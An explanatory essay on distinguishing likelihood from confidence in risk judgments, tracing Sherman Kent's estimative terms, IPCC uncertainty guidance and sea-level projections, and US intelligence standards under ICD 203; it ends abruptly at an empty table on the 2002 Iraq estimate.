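# Separating confidence from likelihood in climate, intelligence and AI risk assessments

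## What is the difference between how likely something is and how sure the assessor is?

A risk assessment can report both likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the probability that an event occurs or that a quantity falls in a given range, while confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support a judgment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, has a separate vocabulary for each, and so do the US intelligence agencies. AI developers now publish judgments about the dangers of their own products and have to decide whether to report both.

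Two coins show the difference between likelihood and confidence. The first has landed heads in 49 of 98 tosses. Nobody has tossed the second, and nobody knows who made it or whether it is bent. A sensible assessor would say that each coin has a one-half probability of landing heads on the next toss, basing the first estimate on the coin's record and the second on having no reason to favor either side.

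Statisticians have a compact notation for this. Every coin has some long-run share of heads, *p*, between 0 (never heads) and 1 (always heads). The assessor does not know *p*, but can draw a curve from 0 to 1 that is high where a value of *p* seems plausible and low where it does not. The beta distribution is a family of such curves. Each is written Beta(*a*, *b*), and its height at *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1). The numbers *a* and *b* are easiest to read as counts of heads and tails that each start at 1. The untested coin is then Beta(1,1), a flat line, with every value of *p* equally plausible. Adding 49 heads and 49 tails gives Beta(50,50), a hump with about 95 percent of its area between 0.40 and 0.60. The probability of heads on the next toss is the mean of the curve, *a*/(*a*+*b*), which is 1/2 for both the tested and the untested coin.

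If each coin is now tossed once and lands heads, *a* increases by 1 for both. The probability for the tested coin rises to 51/101, about 0.505, while the probability for the untested coin rises to 2/3. Ten heads in a row would raise them to about 0.55 and 0.92. A reader who had seen only "50 percent" for each coin could not have known that the two probabilities would change by such different amounts.

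John Maynard Keynes called the missing quantity "weight" in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 treatise on probability. For Keynes, probability depends on the balance between favorable and unfavorable evidence, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. In the coin example, the balance is *a*/(*a*+*b*) and the weight is *a*+*b*. Few real questions can be measured this simply. Keynes thought that people could compare the weights of two arguments only in a restricted class of cases, and he was unsure how much the idea mattered. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, found that there was still no generally accepted way to formalize weight.

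### Four meanings of "low"

Two further terms complete the basic vocabulary. Severity is how much harm an event would do if it happened. A risk level is a single label, such as "low" or "high", that an assessor gives to a hazard or to an AI system. All four terms can take the same adjective, as in an engineer's report on an old dam:

- Likelihood: "The chance that the dam fails this year is low."
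- Confidence: "Our confidence in that figure is low, because nobody has inspected the foundations in decades."
- Severity: "The harm from a failure would be low, because the valley below is empty."
- Risk level: "The dam is low risk."

If an engineer shortens any of these to "Dam: low", the reader cannot tell which one the engineer meant. Confusing likelihood with confidence does the most harm, because a reader who mistakes low confidence for low likelihood may relax when they should send an inspector. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) describes risk as a function of probability and consequence, so a "low" risk level might refer to a remote catastrophe or a frequent nuisance. It also doesn't show whether the rating came from a thorough inspection or from none.

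### What people mean by "confidence"

People react to the difference between the two coins. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described one urn with exactly 50 red and 50 black balls, and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most of the people he asked did not care which color they bet on within either urn, but they preferred to draw from the urn with the known mix, whichever color was to win. Ellsberg acknowledged that he had questioned them informally. He attributed the preference to "ambiguity", a quality that depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the information and that determines how confident a person is in an estimate. This list complicates the vocabulary because information can rate high on one item and low on another, such as when there is plenty of it but it conflicts.

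*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports that "confidence" in intelligence work most commonly refers to the quality of the evidence, which it defines as how little a judgment depends on what the analyst assumed beforehand. A doctor can tell a patient that she almost certainly does not have a rare disease merely because hardly anyone has it. Another doctor might give the same tiny probability after a long series of tests, and would have much better grounds for it. Evidence can also be equally good for different probabilities, as with the chances that a card from a shuffled deck is black, a diamond or an ace.

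Agreement among experts is a separate matter. Climate scientists can run detailed simulations that involve little guesswork and still reach different answers because their models differ. When President Obama asked how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was in the compound at Abbottabad, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95 percent and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60. Morell attributed the gap to experience. The team had had a run of recent successes, while he remembered the mistaken judgments about Iraq's weapons. Agreement can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn climate authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own assessments before the discussion starts.

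"Confidence" may also refer to how much an estimate might change, which depends partly on what anyone can still find out. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of the probability that the United States and China go to war by 2030. Any answer is speculative and experts will disagree, but more study is unlikely to change the answer much in the time available. Likewise, the estimate of one half for the untested coin is open to change only because somebody can toss it. If nobody could, the estimate would stay the same even though no evidence supports it.

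Confidence can also mean a feeling of conviction. Courts exclude hearsay partly because jurors can become convinced by it. Official definitions have included this feeling too. According to a National Intelligence University paper that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released in 2024, guidance issued by a senior US intelligence official in 2013 described analytic confidence as the "degree of conviction" in a judgment, reflecting mainly trust in the sources. It is also easy to confuse conviction with likelihood. Someone who is "90 percent confident" of rain is giving the probability of rain. When political psychologists call officials overconfident, they mean, as Friedman (2025) explains in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, that the officials consistently assign too much certainty to their judgments, which is a criticism of their probabilities.

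These distinctions determine whether some statements make sense. The university's paper gives a made-up example, "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow", and says it would be nonsensical to follow it with a statement of low confidence. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush something very similar. He was sure that a reactor in the Syrian desert belonged to a weapons program, but he gave the judgment with low confidence because his analysts could not find the program's other parts. If confidence means the quality of evidence about the case at hand, Hayden's statement was coherent, because his certainty rested mostly on background knowledge of what such a reactor is for.

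If confidence means how far the estimate might move, the paper has a point, because a judgment whose probability could well fall sharply should not be called "almost certain". A consistent assessor's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 95 percent can therefore see at most a 10 percent chance of later dropping to 50 percent or below.

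Confidence in this sense differs from a statistician's confidence interval. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range produced by a fixed procedure that, over many repeated samples, would give ranges containing the true value 95 percent of the time. For the tested coin, the interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. The calculation accounts for chance variation in the tosses but assumes that everything else is correct, including that somebody really made the 98 tosses. If the record was invented, the calculation would still give the same narrow interval, but the assessor should have no confidence in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell climate authors that confidence in the IPCC's sense is distinct from "statistical confidence" and should not be read as a probability. Current US intelligence usage also keeps confidence separate from probability.

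### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

Words for likelihood caused trouble well before anyone tried to standardize words for confidence. In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment, on a possible invasion of Yugoslavia, whose communist government had broken with Moscow. The CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a briefing file from that spring, reproduces the conclusion. The agencies could not tell whether the Kremlin had decided to attack, but they believed military and propaganda preparations in the Soviet satellite states made an attack in 1951 "a serious possibility".

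A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had presided over the text, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, with the rest in between, though they had all approved the same sentence. Kent told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay for the CIA's in-house journal, and recalled that the disagreement within the board shook him more than the misunderstanding with the chairman.

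The agencies kept using the phrase anyway. In May 1951 they returned to the question in the *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29*, after new reports of Bulgarian divisions near the Yugoslav border and of closed consulates. They decided that the reports gave "added emphasis" to the "serious possibility". This could mean that the odds had risen, or that the odds were the same and the evidence for them was better.

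Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, set out to match words for likelihood with numerical odds. They first tried to assign odds to each of eleven phrases, but gave up because the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands between certainty and impossibility.

| Term | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
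| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The right-hand column gives the width of each word's band, which is unrelated to how sure the analyst is. On this scale, Kent's own estimate of 65 percent falls just inside "probable", and the colleague's 20 percent is at the bottom of "probably not". If the board had had to choose a row, it would probably have discovered the disagreement before publication.

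Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible, and for which they could give no odds. He also wanted them to use the word without modifiers, which ruled out phrases like "serious possibility."

The scheme had a mixed reception. Kent complained that the "poets" among his colleagues thought such precision bogus and liked being able to write "may well". Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, in the same issue of the journal, gave Kent some support. It reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) later printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates (Marchio, 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*). But the effort to quantify did not prevail, according to the editor's note to a CIA reprint of Kent.

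Even if Kent's table had been fully adopted, it would have covered only likelihood. Kent knew that some judgments rest on better evidence than others. His essay opens with a briefing officer who says that an airfield is "almost certainly" military, based on strong circumstantial evidence, and that its owners will "probably" lengthen the runway, based on almost none. Kent's scale expresses that difference in evidence as a difference in odds. Under his rules, the tested coin is labelled "chances about even". The untested coin either gets the same label, which hides the lack of test results, or is called "possible", which gives no number. Mastrandrea and colleagues guard against the first mistake by telling IPCC authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know.

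In January 1976 the DIA tried adding a second scale. Its analysts marked judgments with a percentage for the probability and a letter, A, B or C, for their confidence in the source material. The agency asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied, too few to support strong conclusions about readers in general. Most of them liked the percentages, but few were enthusiastic about the letters. That July, Marchio writes, the agency extended the percentages to all major judgments in one of its main product lines and dropped the letters.

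## How does the IPCC decide between a confidence level and a likelihood?

The IPCC kept a separate confidence scale, unlike the DIA, which dropped its own within months. Under rules dating from 2010, IPCC authors first judge how good the evidence for a finding is and how much experts agree on it. In most cases this gives them a confidence level. If the evidence also supports a probability, they state a likelihood instead and usually leave out the confidence level, so most findings carry only one of the two measures.

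### Two scales with numbers

The IPCC has completed six full assessments since 1990. Working Group I assesses the physical science of climate, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and how people can adapt, and Working Group III the ways to cut emissions. Each group writes a summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line. Far more people read the summaries than the chapters.

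O'Reilly recounts in *Uncertainty* that only Working Group I used formal terms for uncertainty in the IPCC's first assessment, and that Working Group II added statements of confidence in the second. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first shared guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment Report, and assigned numerical values to the confidence levels. Working Group III did not adopt the guidance.

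The IPCC (2005) kept numbers for confidence in its guidance for the Fourth Assessment Report, which came out in 2007.

| Confidence in 2005 | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|
| Very high | At least 9 in 10 |
| High | About 8 in 10 |
| Medium | About 5 in 10 |
| Low | About 2 in 10 |
| Very low | Less than 1 in 10 |

The same guidance had a likelihood scale close to today's, on which "likely" meant a probability above 66 percent. Authors could use confidence to describe how sure they were that a model, an analysis or a statement was correct, and likelihood to describe how probable a well-defined outcome was.

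This distinction is hard to maintain when both scales use probabilities. "Sea level will rise by at least 30 centimeters this century" is a statement that may be correct and also describes an outcome that may occur, so an author who put the chance at 80 percent could have called it "likely" or given it "high confidence".

The bottom of the 2005 confidence scale was more awkward, because "low confidence" meant that a claim had about 2 chances in 10 of being correct. An author with almost no evidence about whether a lake would dry up might naturally assign "low confidence" to the claim that it will. But that would give the lake about 8 chances in 10 of surviving, or "high confidence", which is a fairly strong prediction to make with almost no evidence.

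The guidance also included a scale without numbers for the amount of evidence and the level of agreement among experts. Working Group I mostly used likelihood, Working Group II mostly used confidence, and Working Group III used only evidence and agreement. These differences were partly due to subject matter. Physical scientists can measure temperatures and run models of the atmosphere, while Working Group III has to consider how people will respond to a carbon tax.

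### The crop yields that might halve

After errors in the Fourth Assessment Report led to a public controversy, the InterAcademy Council, an organization of science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. In *Climate change assessments* (2010), the council found that authors had often ignored the guidance and had reported high confidence in statements with little evidence.

Its main example came from Working Group II's summary for policymakers, which said that in some African countries "yields from rain-fed agriculture could be reduced by up to 50% by ...". The summary gave this claim high confidence, meaning about 8 chances in 10 of being correct, based on only a small number of unpublished studies. A rating for evidence and agreement would have shown how weak the support was.

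The reviewers added in a footnote that "up to" arguably made the claim certain to be true, since a fall of 1 percent would satisfy it as well as a fall of 50 percent. The label still overstated the evidence for a disastrous loss of harvests.

Other findings were too vague to test. The same summary expressed very high confidence that nearly all European regions would suffer some future impacts of climate change. Many of its 71 conclusions about future impacts gave no date or emissions scenario. The reviewers thought that authors should not assign probabilities to statements like these.

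They also doubted that Working Group I needed two scales. One could have very high confidence, they wrote, that a throw of two fair dice is extremely unlikely to give two sixes (the probability is 1 in 36, or about 3 percent), but they asked why one wouldn't just say that it is extremely unlikely. They wanted every summary to rate evidence and agreement. Where numbers were appropriate, they thought the likelihood scale would be enough, because researchers should not assign a probability unless they trust the evidence.

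The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, which covers the rules for the Fourth and Fifth Assessment Reports, includes a reply to each recommendation. The IPCC kept the five confidence terms but removed their numbers so that readers would not mistake them for probabilities. It also made evidence and agreement the basis for every key finding, whatever label the finding received.

### From evidence to a label

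The new rules are in the guidance note by Mastrandrea and colleagues. An author team starts with the evidence, which may include data, theory, model results, expert judgment and an understanding of the physical mechanism. The team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good evidence agree.

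Next the team rates agreement across the scientific community, not just among the authors, as low, medium or high. Agreement is different from consistency. Three small studies may all give the same result, but experts may still dispute it because all three used a poor method.

The two ratings can combine in nine ways, and the combination determines whether the team can go further.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
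|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or likelihood if possible | Confidence or likelihood if possible | Confidence or likelihood |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Ratings only | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible |

"Ratings only" means that the team reports only "limited evidence, low agreement". In any cell marked "if possible", the team also reports only the evidence and agreement ratings when it cannot justify more. For the three cells without a specific rule, the team has to use its own judgment.

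A team that can go further combines its ratings of evidence and agreement into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams could assign different levels to the same combination.

Merging the ratings also loses information. "Medium confidence" may mean that experts agree based on little evidence, or that they disagree despite plenty of it. To find out which, a reader has to look up the traceable account, the passage in the chapter where the team explains how it weighed the evidence and the agreement. Authors must write one for every key finding.

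Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern, and to explain why they are presenting such findings. This keeps guesses about minor matters out of the reports, so the share of high-confidence findings in a report is a poor measure of how much climate scientists know.

If the team can also put a probability on the finding, it can use the likelihood scale. The probability may come from statistics, models or a survey of experts.

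| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may add "extremely likely" (95–100 percent), "more likely than not" (above 50 percent) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5 percent).

Most of the IPCC's likelihood terms overlap, unlike Kent's five bands, which covered separate parts of the probability scale. Anything "very likely" is also "likely", so a team that writes "likely" commits itself only to a minimum probability. The InterAcademy reviewers had complained about this overlap, since an event with a probability of 55 percent is both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not". Mastrandrea and colleagues kept the overlap and called the boundaries "fuzzy". They prefer that authors with enough information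 give a full probability distribution or a numerical range, such as 90 to 95 percent.

Since 2005, IPCC guidance has barred authors from writing "about as likely as not" out of ignorance. Authors assessing the untested coin would have to report that the evidence is limited and give no likelihood.

Authors can also state a finding as fact, without any label, if the evidence is overwhelming. O'Reilly describes an exchange about this in 2021, when governments were approving a Working Group I summary. The German delegation asked why it was only "virtually certain" that the land surface would continue to warm more than the ocean surface. The authors replied that they could not call it a fact because natural variability could hide the difference for a time.

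When a finding has the form "if this happens, that will follow", authors should rate the cause and the effect separately, especially if the effect would be severe. For example, engineers may be sure that a dam's failure would flood a valley but have little idea whether the dam will fail. A single rating for the whole chain would reflect their doubt about the dam failing, and readers would not learn how sure they are that a failure would cause a flood.

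### Criteria A to F

Mastrandrea and colleagues also list six situations, lettered A to F, and match each to a kind of label. The examples in the table are invented and concern the summer flow of a river in a warming region.

| | What the authors know | What they report | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The direction of change is unclear, or they understand the processes poorly | Evidence and agreement, without confidence | The flow could rise or fall |
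| B | The direction, but not the size | Confidence if possible | The flow will fall |
| C | The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible | The flow will fall by tens of percent |
| D | A range | Likelihood if possible, otherwise confidence | The flow will fall by 10 to 30 percent |
| E | The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | Likelihood, with confidence "high" or "very high" | A fall of more than 10 percent is very likely |
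| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, with confidence "high" or "very high" | The median fall is 20 percent, with a 5 percent chance of more than 35 |

The 2005 guidance had a similar list, labelled a hierarchy, and authors went as far down it as they thought appropriate. Since 2010 they have had to choose the description that gives readers the most information.

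Under criterion A, a team that cannot tell whether the river will rise or fall should not assign even "low confidence", because it has no finding to be confident about. It should instead describe what the flow depends on and the conditions under which it would rise or fall.

From D onward, authors also have to consider values outside the range. A 60 percent fall in the river's flow may be improbable, but a town that takes its drinking water from the river needs to know it is possible. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore ask authors to report on the tails of a distribution, its least probable values at either end, and to give numbers for them where they can.

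### The confidence level that goes unstated

Under criteria E and F, a team should have high or very high confidence before it states a likelihood, and it then does not need to mention the confidence. "Very likely" with nothing after it therefore means a probability of at least 90 percent, with at least high confidence in the basis for it. Readers can easily miss this rule and suppose that the team never rated its confidence.

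An author following the 2010 rules would write that rolling two sixes with a pair of dice is "extremely unlikely" without adding a confidence level, as the InterAcademy reviewers wanted.

A finding that carries only a confidence level does not express a probability. For example, the IPCC's *Changes to the underlying scientific-technical assessment* (2021), a list of edits to the sea-level chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report, states with "high confidence" that the loss of ice on land was the largest contributor to sea-level rise between 2006 and 2018. In 2007 a reader could have translated this label into about 8 chances in 10. Now it only shows that the authors rated the evidence and the agreement highly.

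The rule allows exceptions. Authors may omit the confidence level only if it is high or very high, which implies that a team with less confidence can still give a probability if it states its confidence level. Under criterion D, authors should give a likelihood "when possible", with no minimum level of confidence. They can therefore label a range both "likely" and "medium confidence", though this is unusual. The IPCC's best-known sea level projections carry both labels.

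### Sea level in 2100

The sea rises because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the ocean. The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are the hardest part to predict. Much of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it in place. If the shelves broke up, the ice behind them could flow into the sea much faster, but scientists do not know how soon this might happen or how fast the ice would flow.

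Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, compared how successive IPCC reports had handled uncertainty about sea-level rise. The first three reports treated a rapid loss of Antarctic ice as improbable. In 1995 the authors acknowledged that a lack of knowledge limited their ability to quantify the risk, but still called the likelihood of a major rise by 2100 "low". The 2001 report used "very unlikely". These terms would have reassured readers, although the authors had poor grounds for giving any probability.

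By the time of the Fourth Assessment Report, researchers had observed changes in the ice sheets that existing models could not explain. The report concluded that the likelihood of faster ice flow could not be assessed, so it gave no "likely" range or best estimate for sea level rise. It published a table of projections "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flows" and warned in the text that larger values were possible. The underlying chapter estimated that faster flow might add up to 0.17 meters by the 2090s under the highest emissions, but did not include this in the totals.

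Some observers called this refusal courageous, while others expected it to confuse people because the totals included only some ice-sheet processes. Kopp and colleagues think some users may have planned with only the numbers in the table. British planners did better, drawing up a separate high-end scenario in 2009 that went beyond the IPCC's table.

The Fifth Assessment Report again gave "likely" ranges. It took the range that covered 90 percent of the model results and said, with "medium confidence", that the true value was "likely" to fall inside it. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, called this argument "rather ad-hoc". The report had expressed doubt about the models twice, by lowering the probability from 90 percent to about 66 percent and by adding a confidence level.

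Many users missed both signals. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on these ranges without an IPCC author to explain them. Four treated the "likely" range as having a 90 percent probability, and one used the official meaning of at least 66 percent. None used the meaning the chapter team later said it had intended, about 66 percent.

In the Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC separated the two kinds of doubt. It collected several probability distributions for sea level rise by 2100, each based on a different way of modeling the ice sheets. Two came from projects that had combined the results of many ice-sheet models. The IPCC judged that there was medium agreement between the projects and gave these two distributions medium confidence.

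They then merged the distributions into one range, which runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd percentile among them. Within a single distribution, the sea has a 17 percent chance of staying below the 17th percentile and an 83 percent chance of staying below the 83rd, so it has a 66 percent chance of falling between the two.

Suppose one method gives 0.6 and 0.9 meters for these percentiles, and another gives 0.7 and 1.0. The merged range is then 0.6 to 1.0 meters. Under either method, the probability of a value in this range is at least 66 percent, so "likely" is correct whichever method is better. The range widens as the methods disagree more.

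According to the IPCC, the sea is likely to rise 0.28 to 0.55 meters above its 1995–2014 average by 2100 with very low emissions. With very high emissions, the likely range is 0.63 to 1.01 meters. Both ranges include only processes that scientists can project with at least medium confidence.

The IPCC covered the remaining processes in a second, wider set of projections. These also drew on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse once the ice shelves in front of them have gone, and on a formal survey of ice-sheet experts. The IPCC gave the whole set low confidence because evidence for the collapsing cliffs was limited and agreement was low. It could make these projections for only two emissions scenarios, one low and one very high, although current policies lead to something in between.

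According to the summary for policymakers, as quoted by RealClimate, a sea level rise "approaching 2 m by 2100" "cannot be ruled out" under very high emissions. In a figure for the later Synthesis Report, the IPCC drew the high-end projection as a dashed curve and explained in the caption that it had left this projection out of the likely range because of low confidence.

A harbor engineer needs both statements. The likely range alone implies at most a 17 percent chance of more than 1.01 meters of sea level rise under very high emissions. But this figure accounts only for the processes included in the range, so the true chance may be higher, and the IPCC does not say by how much.

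The right choice for the engineer depends on what is being built. A 2019 IPCC special report noted that planners who can easily change course later often use the likely range, while those deciding on critical infrastructure also consider higher values, including some from low-confidence methods. US federal agencies have also used the new projections, and lowered their highest sea-level scenario for 2100 from 2.5 meters to 2.0.

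Kopp and colleagues argue that this approach will help officials weigh the two kinds of uncertainty. Some of them helped write the chapter, so they were partly judging their own work. One weakness of the approach is that the IPCC describes the fast loss of ice as "low-likelihood, high-impact", but says in the same chapter that limited understanding makes these processes deeply uncertain. If scientists cannot assign a probability to this loss, it is unclear how they know that the probability is low. The 1995 report had the same problem.

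### What authors do in practice

Calibrated terms, whose meanings the IPCC has fixed in advance, have become much more common in its reports. O'Reilly cites Mach and colleagues (2017), who found more of them in the Fifth Assessment Report than in the Fourth. Janzwood (2020) then found a further increase in three special reports from 2018 and 2019, on global warming of 1.5°C, land, and the oceans and frozen regions. The summaries of the Fourth Assessment Report averaged 4.3 such terms per page, compared with about 11 in the summaries of the two 2019 reports.

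Confidence terms accounted for most of the increase. They made up 79 percent of the calibrated terms in the summary on 1.5°C, 94 percent in the one on land and 98 percent in the one on the oceans. Ratings of evidence and agreement had almost disappeared from the summaries, with none in the one on 1.5°C and 1.5 percent or less in the other two. Authors still used these ratings in the chapters, but converted them into confidence levels for the wider audience. The InterAcademy reviewers had instead asked for the ratings in every summary, so that policymakers could see when a claim rested on a few studies.

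The choice of scale also depends on who is writing. In the report on 1.5°C, one chapter had 42 percent of all the authors with a Working Group I background and 71 percent of the likelihood terms. The chapter's subject may explain part of this, because physical climate science produces more probabilities than policy research does. But a confidence level may reflect only the habits of the field, rather than the lack of an available probability.

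Teams have also applied the rule about likelihood unevenly. For the report on the oceans, some authors had numerical projections for glaciers but considered the models too simple, so they left out the likelihood and wrote "medium confidence", as criterion E would suggest. One of them admitted that the team had not done this consistently and was unsure whether it should. In one chapter of the report on land, the team wrote that large changes in land use "will likely be necessary", apparently without any probability in mind. This "likely" was not in italics, which the IPCC uses for calibrated terms, but few readers would notice.

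Findings with low certainty were fairly common in the chapters of the special reports but rare in the summaries. Summaries have little space, and authors expect government delegates to ask why they are reporting something they know little about. O'Reilly quotes an author who called this a "reality check". The rarity of these findings follows from the advice to reserve low confidence for major concerns, though the 2-meter sea-level rise shows that they can still reach the summaries. But policymakers who read only the summary will see a field that looks more certain than it does in the chapters.

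The IPCC chose not to revise the 2010 note before the Sixth Assessment Report, partly so that readers could compare its findings with earlier ones. It is unclear whether the Seventh Assessment Report's authors will have new guidance. In October 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2025), governments were still trying to agree on a workplan for that report.

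## What do US intelligence standards require?

US intelligence agencies also separate likelihood from confidence, and their analysts must put any confidence level in a different sentence from the likelihood. IPCC authors generally need high confidence before they state a probability, but the US rules encourage analysts to state one even on limited evidence, provided they explain how limited it is.

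Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), applies to all US intelligence agencies. Under it, analysts who make a major judgment should state how likely the event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. They should also explain what causes the uncertainty, such as old information or a gap in coverage, and how far the judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should name developments that would make them more or less certain.

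### Seven bands and two rows of words

The directive has one scale for likelihood, with two sets of words for it.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
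| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Analysts must use these words when they express a likelihood, and the directive strongly encourages them to use only one set. If they mix the two sets, they must add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same probability. Otherwise a reader might think that "probable" on one page and "likely" on the next mean different probabilities.

The US bands touch but do not overlap, unlike the IPCC's. The IPCC's "likely" covers any probability from 66 percent up, so it includes an event with a probability of 90 percent, which a US analyst should call "very likely". An event at 60 percent is "likely" only on the US scale. An official reading climate and intelligence reports about the same drought would need to keep both scales in mind.

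The US scale has no term for "we cannot tell". Under a separate standard in the directive, analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments" to reduce the risk of being wrong. An IPCC author would give no likelihood for the untested coin, but a US analyst could write "roughly even chance" and explain that nobody has tossed it.

Marchio reported in 2014 that ODNI's draft let analysts choose between numerical probabilities and words. The final text prints the percentages under the words but leaves unclear whether an analyst may write "70 percent" instead of "likely".

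### What confidence may rest on

According to the directive, confidence "may be based on" the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. The directive does not explain how to weigh these factors, and it does not define high, moderate or low confidence. Analysts do not have to use these labels and could instead describe the sources and their weaknesses in a paragraph.

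The list does not include agreement among experts, which is one of the two things IPCC authors rate. The directive addresses it separately by telling analysts to alert readers to significant differences between agencies. Readers can then see who disagrees and about what, which they could not learn from a confidence level that already took the disagreement into account.

If analysts use a confidence label, they "must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood" in the same sentence. Suppose an analyst expects a dock strike on the word of one informant. The analyst may write: "The dockworkers will probably strike this week. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on a single untested source." The analyst may not write: "We have low confidence that the dockworkers will probably strike." A reader could easily take the second version to mean that a strike is doubtful.

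The rule against combining confidence and likelihood in one sentence still allows some unclear sentences. "We have high confidence that the dockworkers will strike" is allowed because it states only confidence, but the reader has to guess the probability. An analyst who writes it has arguably neglected the more general instruction to indicate how likely an event is, though that instruction uses "should" where the rule uses "must".

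ODNI has since amended the directive twice without changing any of this. One amendment concerned the official who hears complaints about biased analysis, and the other required annual training in the standards. The training was needed, since the DoD Office of Inspector General (2023) found that new analysts at four US military organizations had not been trained in the directive during the Covid-19 pandemic.

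ODNI does not appear to have published a revision of the directive in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026, ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included it, with a notice that all such policies were under review. The list gives no dates for individual directives, so the directive could have changed without the list showing it.

*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former analyst in The Cipher Brief, proposes replacing the official scale's seven probability bands with four. The analyst had written and edited thousands of assessments and recalled that only a tiny share used the official framework, because most analysts wrote "likely" or "unlikely". Both words are on the official scale, so it is hard to know how many of these analysts were following it. The analyst also complains that the scale requires judgments to within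 five percentage points. This is roughly true of the two bands at the extremes, but "likely" and "unlikely" each cover 25 points.

### Letters for sources, percentages for judgments

Analysts have used "confidence" in several senses. In the 1950s it often meant the margin of error around an estimated number, which is close to how statisticians use the word. The National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024 cites a 1953 memorandum that suggested restating Soviet production statistics to show how much confidence each figure deserved.

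In its 1976 trial, the Defense Intelligence Agency used "confidence" to describe the quality of sources. The Pentagon had pushed for the trial. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth disliked vague phrases such as "it is believed", and his aide Anthony Cordesman complained in October 1975 that readers often had "no way of knowing the reliability of the data". General Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency during 1976, thought that analysts should be able to use numbers if weather forecasters could.

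After the trial, the agency kept the percentages and dropped the letter grades, although the grades were the part that addressed Cordesman's complaint about unreliable data. The grades rated only the sources, whereas confidence in today's directive also covers the analyst's reasoning and knowledge of the subject.

The percentages lasted until at least August 1977. Marchio thinks they faded largely because their sponsors left, Ellsworth in January of that year and Wilson seven months later. An April 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence found little concern about the lack of a numerical scale. Some analysts also feared that numbers would make a hunch look precise. Don Mathis, who had written reports during the trial, added that the agency had not consistently checked how accurate its judgments were. Without such checks, nobody could know whether events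 it put at 70 percent happened about 70 percent of the time.

By the 1980s, "confidence" could also mean likelihood. In 1984, an intelligence committee produced a "Confidence Level Table" after a contentious estimate on Soviet chemical weapons. Despite its title, the table matched expressions of likelihood with probability ranges.

### High confidence in Iraq's weapons

By the early 2000s, the agencies were using explicit confidence levels more often but still did not define them. The best-known example is the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, whose *Key Judgments* (2002) end with a list of confidence labels.

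| Confidence | Judgment |
|---|---|
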